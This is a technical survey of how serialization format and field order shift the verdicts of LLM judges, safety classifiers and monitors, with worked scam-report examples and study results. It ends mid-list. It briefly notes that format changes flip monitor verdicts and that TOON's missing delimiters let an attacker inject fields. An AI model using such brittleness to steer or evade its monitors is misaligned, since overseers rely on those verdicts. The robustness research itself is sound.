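# How serialization format and field order change language model judgments

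## How a record becomes text, and why its order can matter

Serialization means writing structured data as a single string of text. Software stores a customer complaint, a bank transfer or a log entry as a record, which is a set of fields that each have a key (the field's name) and a value. A language model takes in text, so a program has to serialize the record first. It can write the record as JSON, YAML, a table or an ordinary sentence, with the fields in any order. The results are interchangeable to another program, but they are different inputs to a language model, which may answer them differently.

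Format and field order matter most when the model's answer is a verdict. An LLM judge is a language model that scores, ranks or classifies text, often the output of another model. Developers use such judges for tasks such as evaluating other models, labelling model output to build new datasets, and choosing between lines of reasoning on a hard problem (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025, *Set-LLM*). A safety classifier has the narrower task of labelling a prompt, an answer or a conversation as safe or unsafe. A monitor reads the activity of an AI system, such as the commands it ran and the files it opened, and flags suspected misconduct or misuse. People and software act on these verdicts, so they should not depend on incidental details such as whether a logging library sorts its keys alphabetically.

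### One record, four renderings

Take a messaging service whose users can report suspicious messages. For each report the service stores four fields: the message, whether it has verified the sender, how many earlier reports it has had about the sender, and the age of the account. A judge must decide whether the message is a scam. Here is one such record in JSON, with the message first:

```
{"message": "Hi, it's Anna. New number! Can you call me?",
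 "sender_verified": false, "earlier_reports": 3, "account_age_days": 12}
```

The same record with its keys in the opposite order:

```
{"account_age_days": 12, "earlier_reports": 3, "sender_verified": false,
 "message": "Hi, it's Anna. New number! Can you call me?"}
```

In YAML:

```
message: "Hi, it's Anna. New number! Can you call me?"
sender_verified: false
earlier_reports: 3
account_age_days: 12
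```

And as a sentence:

```
An unverified account, 12 days old and with three earlier reports against it,
sent the message "Hi, it's Anna. New number! Can you call me?"
```

Each of these is a rendering, meaning one text version of the record. The message seems harmless by itself, but it looks like the start of an impersonation scam when it comes from a twelve-day-old account with three reports against it. A good verdict therefore depends on considering the fields together.

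A conventional program that looks up `earlier_reports` gets 3 from either JSON version, and the spaces and line breaks between elements make no difference. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, defines an object as an "unordered collection" of name/value pairs and an array as an ordered sequence. The YAML specification also treats keys as unordered. They have to be written in some order, but the specification calls that order a "serialization detail" that software should not use to carry data.

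Bray observes that parsing libraries differ over whether they pass the order of the fields to the calling software. The parallel standard, ECMA-404, dropped the sentence about unordered collections. *Response to Statement from W3C TAG*, a post on a JavaScript standards mailing list, explains that the sentence was dropped because it concerns meaning and has no bearing on whether a text is well-formed. The post adds that the members of an object do appear in some order in the text, and that whatever interprets the text might attach meaning to that order. A language model is one interpreter that might do so.

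Often nobody has chosen the order. In a comment in *tycode_core/ai/json.rs*, a programmer describes a client library for Amazon's model-hosting service that writes keys in effectively random order, so the service treats unchanged data as changed.

### Tokens, positions and causal attention

Before a model can process a rendering, software splits it into tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. JSON's braces and quotation marks become tokens along with the data. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 small edits to text, most of which preserve its meaning, and traces their effects to this step. The model operates on tokens rather than characters or meaning, so an edit that a human reader would skip over can still change the input. Tran lists questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, where doubling a space was enough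 to turn a right answer wrong.

Order comes in next. Language models pass information between tokens by an operation called attention, and attention by itself is blind to order, as Egressy and Stühmer point out. Most models therefore add positional encodings, which depend either on a token's place in the sequence or on the distance between two tokens. Moving a field changes both. Nearly all current chat models also have a causal mask, which limits each token to what came before it. In one layer of attention, token i gets a raw score Zᵢⱼ against each token j, and the mask turns these scores into weights as follows:

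Aᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ≤ᵢ exp(Zᵢₖ) for j ≤ i, and Aᵢⱼ = 0 for j > i

The token then takes the weighted average of what the tokens in its view hold. Later tokens have weight zero, and stacking more layers does not change that. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write the consequence in one line:

hₜ = F(x₁, …, xₜ)

Here hₜ is the hidden state of token t, the model's internal representation of it, and x₁ to xₜ are the tokens up to and including t. Later text can draw on hₜ but cannot revise it. For the reported message this settles which fields can shape the representation of which others:

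| Field | What can shape it, message first | What can shape it, message last |
|---|---|---|
| `message` | no other field | all three other fields |
| `sender_verified` | `message` | `account_age_days`, `earlier_reports` |
| `earlier_reports` | `message`, `sender_verified` | `account_age_days` |
| `account_age_days` | all three other fields | no other field |

When the message comes first, the model encodes "New number! Can you call me?" before it has processed the account's age of twelve days, but when the message comes last, it has already processed all three warning signs. In this respect, the YAML version is like the first JSON version, and the sentence is like the second.

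The verdict comes after the whole record, so the final position has access to every field in either order. Ok and Lee agree, but they argue that the difficulty lies in relating the fields. If the model encoded the message without taking account of the other fields, it must relate them entirely at the last step. A perfect matcher could still do this. To find out whether real models do, Ok and Lee tested 21 open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice reading comprehension. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them.

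They then tested other explanations. Five worked examples in the options-first order recovered only 3.1 points, so unfamiliarity with that order explained little of the gap. The models could repeat the options about equally well in both orders, so they did not seem to be forgetting them while processing the passage. Architecture did matter. Flan-T5, whose encoder attends in both directions, had a gap of 2.3 points. FalconMamba-7B, which processes text strictly left to right but does not use attention, had a gap of 18.5 points, so the problem lies in one-way processing generally. In the most direct test, copying the options' hidden states from the passage-first order into the options-first order raised accuracy by 6 points.

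The mechanism shows that key order can matter, but how much it matters for a record of four short fields has to be measured. Ok and Lee found a gap of 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two whose passages were roughly three to four times as long. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the mask probably hides much less in a small record.

Model providers rely on the same property to reuse computation. OpenAI stores the intermediate states for the opening of a prompt and reuses them for any later request that begins with the same tokens, charging up to 95% less for those tokens. This works because later tokens cannot alter the stored states. The discount also gives anyone who runs a judge at scale a financial reason to put the fixed instructions first and the changing record last, regardless of any effect on the verdicts.

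Training is another cause, separate from attention. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) studied graphs (sets of nodes joined by edges) written out as text. In their dataset, the right answer to one matching task always divided the nodes into two consecutive runs of numbers. Fine-tuned models could learn that shortcut, and their performance dropped when the researchers renumbered the nodes. The researchers distinguish between a serialization's labels, structure and syntax, which correspond fairly well to a record's key names, the order and nesting of its fields, and its format, such as JSON or YAML. Fine-tuning on graph problems made models less sensitive to labels but sometimes more sensitive to structure and syntax. Larger models without that fine-tuning were steadier.

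### From prompt to verdict

A model produces its answer one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and software picks a token and appends it to the text. Then the cycle repeats with the longer text as input. In Herbst and colleagues' notation, slightly adapted, the next token yₜ comes from the distribution

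p(yₜ | task, s(r), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where s(r) is the serialized record. Whatever the model has already written is thus part of the input for what it writes next, and the order of fields in the answer matters for the same reason as the order of fields in the record. A judge that writes its verdict before its reason has settled the verdict without the help of the reason.

Operators usually want an answer that a program can parse, so they write a schema that specifies which fields the answer must contain and the type of each. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by repeating a loop, which Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe in *JSONSchemaBench*. The software works out from the text so far which tokens the schema still permits, masks the rest, samples one of the permitted tokens and appends it to the text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), masking sets the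 score of each forbidden token to minus infinity before the softmax, giving it a probability of zero. Some tools do most of this computation in advance. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how one of them, Outlines, compiles the schema into a finite state machine, which then tracks what may come next.

Suppose the schema allows two verdicts, "scam" and "legitimate", and for simplicity each is a single token. Without the mask, the model would put 50% on "unclear", 30% on "scam" and 20% on "legitimate". The mask removes "unclear", and the softmax raises "scam" to 60% and "legitimate" to 40%. The output gives no sign that the model had put half its probability on "unclear". Anthropic's *structured outputs* guide promises schema-compliant responses by this method, which can guarantee only the form of a response.

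Many current models, called reasoning models, also write out their reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user. This affects how much field order matters, because the reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt and can draw on every field at once. They can, for example, restate the message in light of the account's age. Ok and Lee found that asking their open models to think step by step cut the gap from 14.7 points to 7.5. For Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model run with its built-in reasoning off, the same request cut it from 11.8 to 2.0.

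Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, studied the same mechanism by sending the prompt twice in a row, which lets every token of the second copy draw on the whole of the first. Across 70 pairings of model and test without reasoning, repetition brought a significant gain in 47 and a loss in none, while padding the prompt to the same length with full stops had no effect. With step-by-step reasoning, the benefit mostly disappeared (5 wins, 1 loss, 22 ties), which they attribute to reasoning often starting by repeating parts of the prompt. A format effect may therefore be much smaller in a judge that reasons first than in one that answers at once, though half the effect remained in Ok and Lee's open models.

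### Invariance and flip rate

A judge is invariant if it gives the same verdict for every equivalent rendering. For a record r, two renderings s₁ and s₂ and a judge f:

f(s₁(r)) = f(s₂(r))

Some neural networks satisfy such a condition by construction. Herbst and colleagues give the example of graph neural networks, whose output for a whole graph cannot depend on how the nodes are numbered. Ordinary language models have no such guarantee, although Egressy and Stühmer have built a variant that ignores the order of items within marked sets.

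Reordering a record does not always produce an equivalent one. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) calls an ordering task-preserving if it leaves the information relevant to the task unchanged. Any order of the four fields in the reported message meets this definition. But swapping a question with its reply in a conversation changes what happened, so a judge that then gives a new verdict may be right to do so.

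Where invariance fails, the flip rate measures how often. It is the share of items whose verdict changes when only the rendering changes. For n records:

flip rate = (number of records with f(s₁(rᵢ)) ≠ f(s₂(rᵢ))) / n

The definition assumes that f returns the same verdict whenever it gets the same text. Herbst and colleagues ensured this by using a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from the choice of tokens. Otherwise, some flips happen by chance, and an experimenter has to run the same rendering twice to see how many.

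Accuracy is a poor substitute for the flip rate. If a new key order makes 25 correct verdicts in a thousand wrong and 25 wrong ones correct, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 5%. Tran reports a similar case, though the edit changed wording rather than format. Swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" left net accuracy almost unchanged on every model, while around fifty answers changed on each. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a judge is good either, since a judge that calls every message a scam never flips.

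Testing two field orders is a small sample, since a record with four fields has 24 possible orders. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the share of questions a model answers the same way under every ordering. In one of its examples, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains the character sequence "East", but got it wrong when Clubs and Spades were swapped.

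### Where format enters a judging system

The reported message is only one of the texts in front of a judge. Someone, or some program, has to choose a format and an order in at least five places:

- the record itself, with its key names, its syntax and the order of its fields
- any table inside the record, such as a log of the sender's earlier messages, which software must turn into a one-dimensional string row by row or column by column
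- the judge's instructions, including the rubric (the written description of what each score or label means) and where it stands relative to the record
- the schema for the answer, which fixes the names of the answer's fields and often their order
- the software that writes each of these out

The last is the easiest to overlook, because the model provider controls part of it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, a request becomes a single prompt in a fixed order: tool definitions, system instructions, then messages. Turning on citations changes the system prompt, and on Anthropic's models the reasoning settings also go into the prompt as text. OpenAI puts its own hidden system message before everything the customer sends. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also places a request's top-level instructions after the input. On these models, a rubric kept in those instructions comes after the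 reported message, even if the operator has edited neither.

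## The format of the input: JSON, YAML, Markdown and plain text

In 2023, researchers found that formatting changes as small as deleting a colon could change a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. With the best recent models, most comparisons of JSON, YAML, Markdown and prose show a difference of a few points or none. Large effects still occur in smaller open models and in services that process uploaded files.

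### FormatSpread and the early measurements

Researchers usually reported a model's accuracy under a single prompt format. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy depends on that format. Its tool, FormatSpread, generates formats from a small grammar. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, the capitalisation of the descriptors, the spacing between fields and the numbering of lists, but doesn't change the words. These are smaller changes than switching from JSON to YAML.

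The spread is the gap between the best and the worst format:

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

where m(pᵢ, D) is the accuracy on dataset D under format pᵢ. Running every format on every question would be expensive, so FormatSpread uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. In each round it draws one value from every distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. Half the budget goes on finding the best format and half on finding the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the budget evenly among the formats came within 4.

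Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. For GPT-3.5, the median across 320 formats was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. In a task that involved sorting short passages into four types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised one model's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model systematically preferred wrong labels when the colons were present.

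No format was good for every model. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the result by at least as much. A developer also couldn't find a good format through small improvements, because two small edits in a row moved accuracy in the same direction about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance.

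### Newer models

He et al. (2024) reported that formatting alone could change performance by up to 40%. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) cites that figure but reports much smaller effects in the strongest models. McMillan gave 11 models a description of a database in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON (a compact notation discussed below), had them write queries, and scored only the data each query returned. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with either JSON or TOON. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.484).

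Individual models varied more. The gap between the best and worst format was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 20.1 for the open model Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON. The smaller gaps may well be noise, since the experiment averaged only about a hundred runs for each combination of model, format and method of supplying the description. These models also had to search the files for the parts they needed, so a format that is hard to search could lower accuracy even if the model can interpret it correctly.

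*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared Markdown with plain text for lists of 10 to 160 instructions, measuring how many instructions each of five models followed. Neither format was consistently better for four of them. Gemini Flash, for example, did 5.1 points better with Markdown at 80 instructions and 1.7 points worse at 120. The fifth, Qwen 35B, did better with plain text at five of the six lengths, by 4.8 points at 160 instructions.

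*Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (Pereira, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of JSON with prose. GPT-5.4 had to solve 164 programming problems while meeting a quality requirement, such as readable code. The requirement appeared either as a paragraph or as JSON generated from the same source. The share of problems solved differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, or 2.4 on a stricter set of tests, and none of the differences was significant. This is good evidence that JSON did no harm here, but the study tested one model on problems it nearly always solved, and only the requirement changed format.

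Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, ran a randomized trial with an analysis plan fixed in advance. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 turned short verbal theories into sets of equations. Half the prompts presented the propositions as connected prose, and half put the same propositions under labels such as "HOLD FIXED" and "INTERVENE". Random bits from a public source decided which prompts got which layout. Panossian expected the labels to make the two models' equations behave more alike, but the plan required all 108 criteria to be met, and only 19 were. The labelled layout did bring the equations closer together on one measure, interactions between inputs, though the size of the change depended heavily on the method of analysis. The trial measured agreement between the two models, so it doesn't show how often either model's own answer changed with the layout.

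Format can still matter a great deal before a model has been trained as an assistant. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested two such models on 100 real software bugs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 4.3% when the interaction was in JSON and 33% in Markdown with XML tags. MiMo-V2.5-Base fixed 14.7% and 42%, respectively. The format also applied to the actions the models had to write, so malformed output may explain part of the gap.

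### Uploaded files

The largest recent effects on decisions come from services that accept files. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from four datasets: medical exam questions, patient records, decisions that test for discrimination, and credit-card defaults. They wrote each case as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV (comma-separated values), and uploaded the files to services from OpenAI (GPT-4o), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen-Long). Each service processed each file three times at a temperature of zero, for a total of 48,000 runs.

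The researchers used metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs and so does not require a correct answer. They tested three relations:

- **Decision.** The service should reach the same decision in all four formats. It failed to do so in 41.33% of cases.
- **Evidence.** The facts that the service cites for its decision should be similar in every format. The researchers sorted the cited facts into categories such as age and symptom, and counted a violation when two formats shared less than 30% of the categories cited in either. The violation rate was 25.14%.
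- **Stability.** If the three repeat runs agree in one format, they should also agree in the others. The violation rate was 45.33%.

In one credit-card case, the Google service predicted a default with 80% confidence when it got the record in Markdown, citing the late payment and the balance. When it got the same record in JSON, it predicted no default with 95% confidence, and the evidence it cited included the customer's age, sex and marital status. In 36% of the evidence violations, the cited evidence changed but the decision stayed the same, so checking only the decisions would have missed them.

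Most of the disagreement came from CSV. The table gives flip rates against plain text for the two datasets with known correct answers:

| Service | Exam questions: Markdown | Exam questions: JSON | Exam questions: CSV | Patient records: Markdown | Patient records: JSON | Patient records: CSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9% | 3.3% | 65.7% | 2.1% | 9.2% | 29.8% |
| Anthropic | 4.5% | 10.7% | 74.3% | 23.6% | 14.4% | 22.9% |
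| Google | 2.4% | 6.7% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 13.9% |
| Alibaba | 6.7% | 33.2% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 56.0% |

Some of the effect of format is not visible in accuracy alone. On the exam questions, the Anthropic service scored 55.4% with Markdown and 57.2% with JSON, but its decisions differed between the two formats in 16.1% of cases.

These figures measure whole services, not just the models. OpenAI's service extracted the contents of files by running code, while Anthropic's and Google's parsed them and inserted the result into the prompt, so the same data may have reached the models as quite different text. Some of the flips are also random. When the patient records were in plain text, Markdown or JSON, OpenAI's three repeat runs agreed in more than 95% of cases, but with CSV they agreed in only 14%. The flip rates in the table include this variation.

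Zhang and colleagues also converted every file to the service's best format before processing it. Disagreement between formats nearly vanished, as expected, because every file ended up in the same format. More informatively, OpenAI's accuracy on the patient records rose from 69.9% with CSV to 98.7% after conversion to Markdown.

### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring software does not recognise, and changing the prompt can change how often that happens. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, which varied the instruction wording, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer. They then compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge. Conventional scoring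 used the probabilities that a model assigned to the options in multiple-choice tests, and rules for extracting the answer in most of the others. The LLM judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

On the science test ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point under the LLM judge. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Both methods gave steady results on a mathematics test where the conventional scorer used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, so a good scorer need not be a language model.

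FormatSpread is open to this objection. Sclar and colleagues scored the open models by the probabilities of the options, but scored GPT-3.5 by whether its reply began with the expected answer. A correct reply that opened with "The answer is" would have counted as wrong. The scoring method affected their results. A single small edit moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when they matched the start of the reply, but in 11% when they compared probabilities.

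The objection is much weaker when the output is a single label. If a judge has to answer "scam" or "legitimate" and switches from one to the other, a more lenient scorer can't make the two verdicts agree. Some classifiers take their verdict from the probabilities of the labels. If a format change makes another label the most probable, the verdict has changed, whatever the model would have written in a longer reply. The objection still applies when software searches a judge's free-text reply for a label. The software might find none in "This looks fraudulent" and record a default verdict, so experimenters should count replies with no recognized label separately from flips.

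Hua and colleagues also provide evidence that individual answers change. Human annotators, rather than a rigid scorer, graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which the researchers present as a sign of stability. For the other 27%, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was nearly the same across templates, yet 14% of its sampled questions changed between right and wrong. The 27% figure is not an estimate of how often verdicts flip between JSON and YAML, because agreement across 12 templates is a demanding standard and the templates changed the wording as well as the layout.

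### Compact notations

Providers charge by the token, and JSON uses many tokens on punctuation and repeated keys. Deekeswar (2026), in *ONTO*, counted 79,774 tokens in a JSON file of 1,000 sensor readings, about 42,000 of them in keys. YAML saved only 1–6% on such data because it repeats the keys too. The ONTO notation writes each key once and lists the values after it. Three reports from the messaging service might look like this, with the messages left out:

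```
Reports[3]:
    sender_verified: false|true|false
    earlier_reports: 3|0|1
    account_age_days: 12|840|95
```

This layout saved 46–51%. The saving comes from repetition, so a judge that gets one record at a time would gain almost nothing.

TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation) combines YAML-like indentation with CSV-like rows, while TRON (Token Reduced Object Notation) defines a repeated structure once and then refers to it. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested both formats on the tool descriptions and results that AI agents read. Across five configurations of open models, TOON saved 2–18% of tokens and lowered average accuracy by up to 9 points. TRON saved up to 27% of tokens, and its effect on accuracy ranged from a 3-point gain to a 14-point loss. Results for a single model could vary widely between tests. With TOON, Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on one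 test of tool use and gained 13 points on another.

The token savings can also disappear in use. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that in short prompts, the instructions needed to explain TOON often reduce the savings. In McMillan's experiment, TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, but models used 38% more tokens with them, partly because they needed more searches. *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) found that when models write TOON, their answers are more compact but less reliably well-formed. Kutschka and Geiger cite work by Alshaer showing that TOON's lack of explicit delimiters lets an attacker write text that software later parses as separate fields. This would matter when a model judges suspicious messages, because their senders control part of the record.

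### Why format might matter

Models may handle some formats better because they saw more of them in training. Some of the best evidence comes from Herbst and colleagues, whose models fine-tuned on graph problems did best, on average, with the notation used in that training. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with JSON, while the much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 88% in three of the four notations. McMillan thought unfamiliarity affected the searches. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried patterns from better-known formats before finding the TOON syntax, and in the worst case made 16 attempts, compared with 3 for YAML.

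Kutschka and Geiger also suspect unfamiliarity, but they did not test it by training models on different amounts of TOON. They found that reasoning could compensate. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B did as well with TOON as with JSON, and turning reasoning off lowered its TOON accuracy by 8 points. But another reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, still lost 10 points with TRON.

Familiarity is a poor explanation for the effect of colons in the stereotype task, since prompts with and without colons are both common. Such effects may come from token boundaries, which shift with punctuation and spacing. Sclar and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell which of ten formats a prompt used, with at least 98% accuracy, from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before its first answer token. Tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart also tended to have larger spreads (a correlation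 of 0.42). But every edit in their experiments changed the characters along with the tokens, so isolating the effect of token boundaries would require splitting the same characters into tokens in two different ways.

A third possibility is the distance between a key and its value. JSON repeats `account_age_days` next to every age, whereas in ONTO the model must find the key at the start of the line and count along to the right position. Deekeswar tested GPT-5.4-mini on prompts of 50 sensor readings. The model looked up a device's temperature correctly in every run with JSON, YAML and ONTO, and in 95% of runs when the prompt also explained ONTO. The test was small, with 20 runs per format. The formats also differed in punctuation and in how they grouped values, so the effect of distance alone remains unmeasured.

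## Tables written as text

A judge often needs more than one record. To decide whether a message is a scam, it might get a log of the sender's earlier messages or a table of other accounts that sent the same text. Software has to linearize the table by writing it out row by row or column by column, and either order puts some related cells side by side and others far apart. A small model can find the right cell nearly half the time with one order and almost never with the other.

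### Row-major and column-major text

Suppose four accounts have sent the same message. Row-major text has one account per line, under a header with the column names:

```
sender | earlier_reports | account_age_days
Anna | 3 | 12
Boris | 0 | 840
Chen | 1 | 95
Dina | 5 | 7
```

Column-major text has one column per line. In this version, each line starts with the column's name, as in the ONTO notation:

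```
sender: Anna | Boris | Chen | Dina
earlier_reports: 3 | 0 | 1 | 5
account_age_days: 12 | 840 | 95 | 7
```

Suppose the judge needs the age of Chen's account. In the row-major text, "Chen" and the answer, 95, are on the same line with one cell between them, but nothing on that line identifies 95 as an age. The judge has to work out that `account_age_days` is the third name in the header, then take the third value in Chen's row.

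In the column-major text, 95 is on a line that starts with `account_age_days`, so it is clearly an account age. But nothing on that line connects it to Chen. The model has to match Chen, the third sender, with the third age. Seven other values and two column names lie between "Chen" and 95.

In general, for a table with R rows and C columns, the cell in row i and column j comes at this position among the cells:

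row-major: (i − 1) × C + j

column-major: (j − 1) × R + i

In a table with R rows and C columns, row-major text places neighbours in the same row 1 position apart and neighbours in the same column C positions apart. In column-major text, these distances are R and 1. With four rows and three columns, a lookup never requires counting past four. With 64 columns, a row-major lookup can require matching the 51st name in the header to the 51st value in a row.

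### Relational locality

In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested such lookups on three small models: two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini. They generated 300 tables in each of five shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns, and filled each table's 256 cells with random strings and numbers. The models were given a value in one column and had to find the value in another column of the same row. The researchers wrote every table both ways, keeping the cells, the question and the right answer the same.

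The better layout depended on the table's shape. The table shows which layout had the higher accuracy, and by how many percentage points:

| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | row-major by 42.3 | row-major by 1.3 | column-major by 39.3 |
| Qwen 3B | row-major by 51.7 | row-major by 6.0 | column-major by 35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | row-major by 54.0 | column-major by 17.7 | column-major by 59.0 |

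On the square tables, the differences for the two Qwen models were within the margin of error, while Phi already did clearly better with column-major text.

Nearly all the wrong answers were values from elsewhere in the table, so the researchers could trace each one to its cell. With row-major text and 64 columns, 69% of Qwen Coder's wrong answers came from the correct row but only 4% came from the correct column. Picking cells at random would give 25% and 1.6%. The model had usually found the right record but chosen almost at random among its fields. With column-major text and 64 rows, the pattern reversed, with 77% of wrong answers coming from the correct column and 7% from the correct row. In the scam example, the first kind of error would give Chen's number of earlier reports as the age of Chen's account, and the second would give the age of Dina's account.

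Ma and colleagues call this pattern relational locality, meaning that a model recovers a relation more reliably when the text keeps the related items together. However, the main comparison changed both the order of the values and the placement of the column names. The row-major text listed the names once at the top, while the column-major text put each name beside its values. A second experiment, with 16 table shapes, separated the two changes. Averaged over the shapes, accuracy was 34.0% for row-major text and 36.4% for column-major text with each name beside its values. When the column-major text listed all its names at the top instead, accuracy fell to 6.0%. That version keeps together only the values in the same column, which helps little if the model can't tell which column they belong to.

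In the second experiment, lookups also got harder as tables grew. With row-major text, doubling the number of columns multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.41, which would lower accuracy from 50% to 29%. Doubling the number of rows multiplied the odds by 0.80, which would lower accuracy from 50% to 44%. With locally labelled columns, the number of rows had the larger effect. Doubling it multiplied the odds by 0.41, compared with 0.71 for doubling the number of columns.

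A third experiment comes close to isolating the effect of distance, which the comparisons of JSON with ONTO could not do. Qwen Coder got a list of records such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=river" and had to find the one value that two groups shared. Every value had its label attached, and only the order of the records changed. Accuracy was lower when the groups were fully interleaved than when each group's records were together, falling from 36% to 24% with 8 values per group and from 33% to 11% with 16.

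The models were small and had to answer immediately, the tables were artificial, and the researchers did not identify a mechanism. A larger model that can write out its reasoning might copy the header next to the row it needs and avoid the counting. The logs that monitors read usually have many events and few fields, so the ordinary row-by-row layout suits them. The risk is greater for records with dozens of fields in a format such as CSV, which gives the field names only once.

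### Formats that repeat the column names

JSON can keep both relations together by writing each row as an object, so that a row's values stay side by side and each value has its column name next to it. Ma and colleagues did not test this layout, but *TABQAWORLD* (2026) compared it with Markdown and LaTeX, which both give the column names once at the top. Models were slightly more accurate overall with JSON. They did better on lookups but worse when they had to compute something across several rows in order, which the researchers attribute to the extra text.

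*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for JSON, but only in some models. The benchmark has 28,136 questions about real tables, covering 25 tasks such as finding errors, matching columns and writing database queries. The researchers tested two reasoning models (GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1) and two chat models (GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3) with tables in Markdown, CSV, JSON and HTML. The chat models did best with JSON, mainly because it made values easier to match to columns in long tables. Format affected the reasoning models much less, although they still did worst with HTML.

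Models still had trouble counting. In one error that Xing and colleagues examined, a model chose the right operation but applied it to the wrong column because it had counted the sixth column as the fifth. In a test that hid a single fact in a large table, GPT-4o did worse the further right the fact was. All four formats in the benchmark write tables row by row, so relational locality predicts this error.

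Other recent comparisons also find small differences, but they don't agree on the best format:

- *TeleTables* (2026) tested open models on tables from telecommunications standards. HTML was best for most of them. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 85.6% with HTML and 83.6% with JSON or Markdown. Markdown used 42% fewer tokens than HTML.
- *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested 11 AI agents on questions about a large collection of documents. Seven did better with HTML than with Markdown, mostly by a modest margin, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.
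- *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) found that open models did about equally well with both on one set of financial questions. On another, Markdown ranged from 0.5 points worse to 4.7 points better.

HTML can represent merged cells and multi-level headers, which Markdown flattens. This may explain why HTML did well on tables from published documents. It did poorly in *MMTU*, possibly because the tables there average about 33,000 cells and so need many tags.

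### Shuffled rows and columns

Reordering the rows or columns of a table usually leaves its information unchanged, just as reordering the keys of a JSON object does. Xing and colleagues shuffled the rows, the columns or both, and all four models performed worse. Shuffling columns did more harm than shuffling rows, even though the researchers left the three leftmost columns in place because these often identify each row's subject.

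*The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because moving a column in row-major text changes the order inside every row, while moving a row leaves the order inside it intact.

The effect was much less regular in *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how consistently models handle tables. It draws 100 questions from each of nine datasets and 79 from a tenth, and writes each table in seven formats:

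- HTML, CSV, JSON and Markdown
- "indexed row major", which numbers each row
- a line of Python code that builds the table as a data frame, column by column
- plain concatenation, which runs all the cells together with only spaces between them

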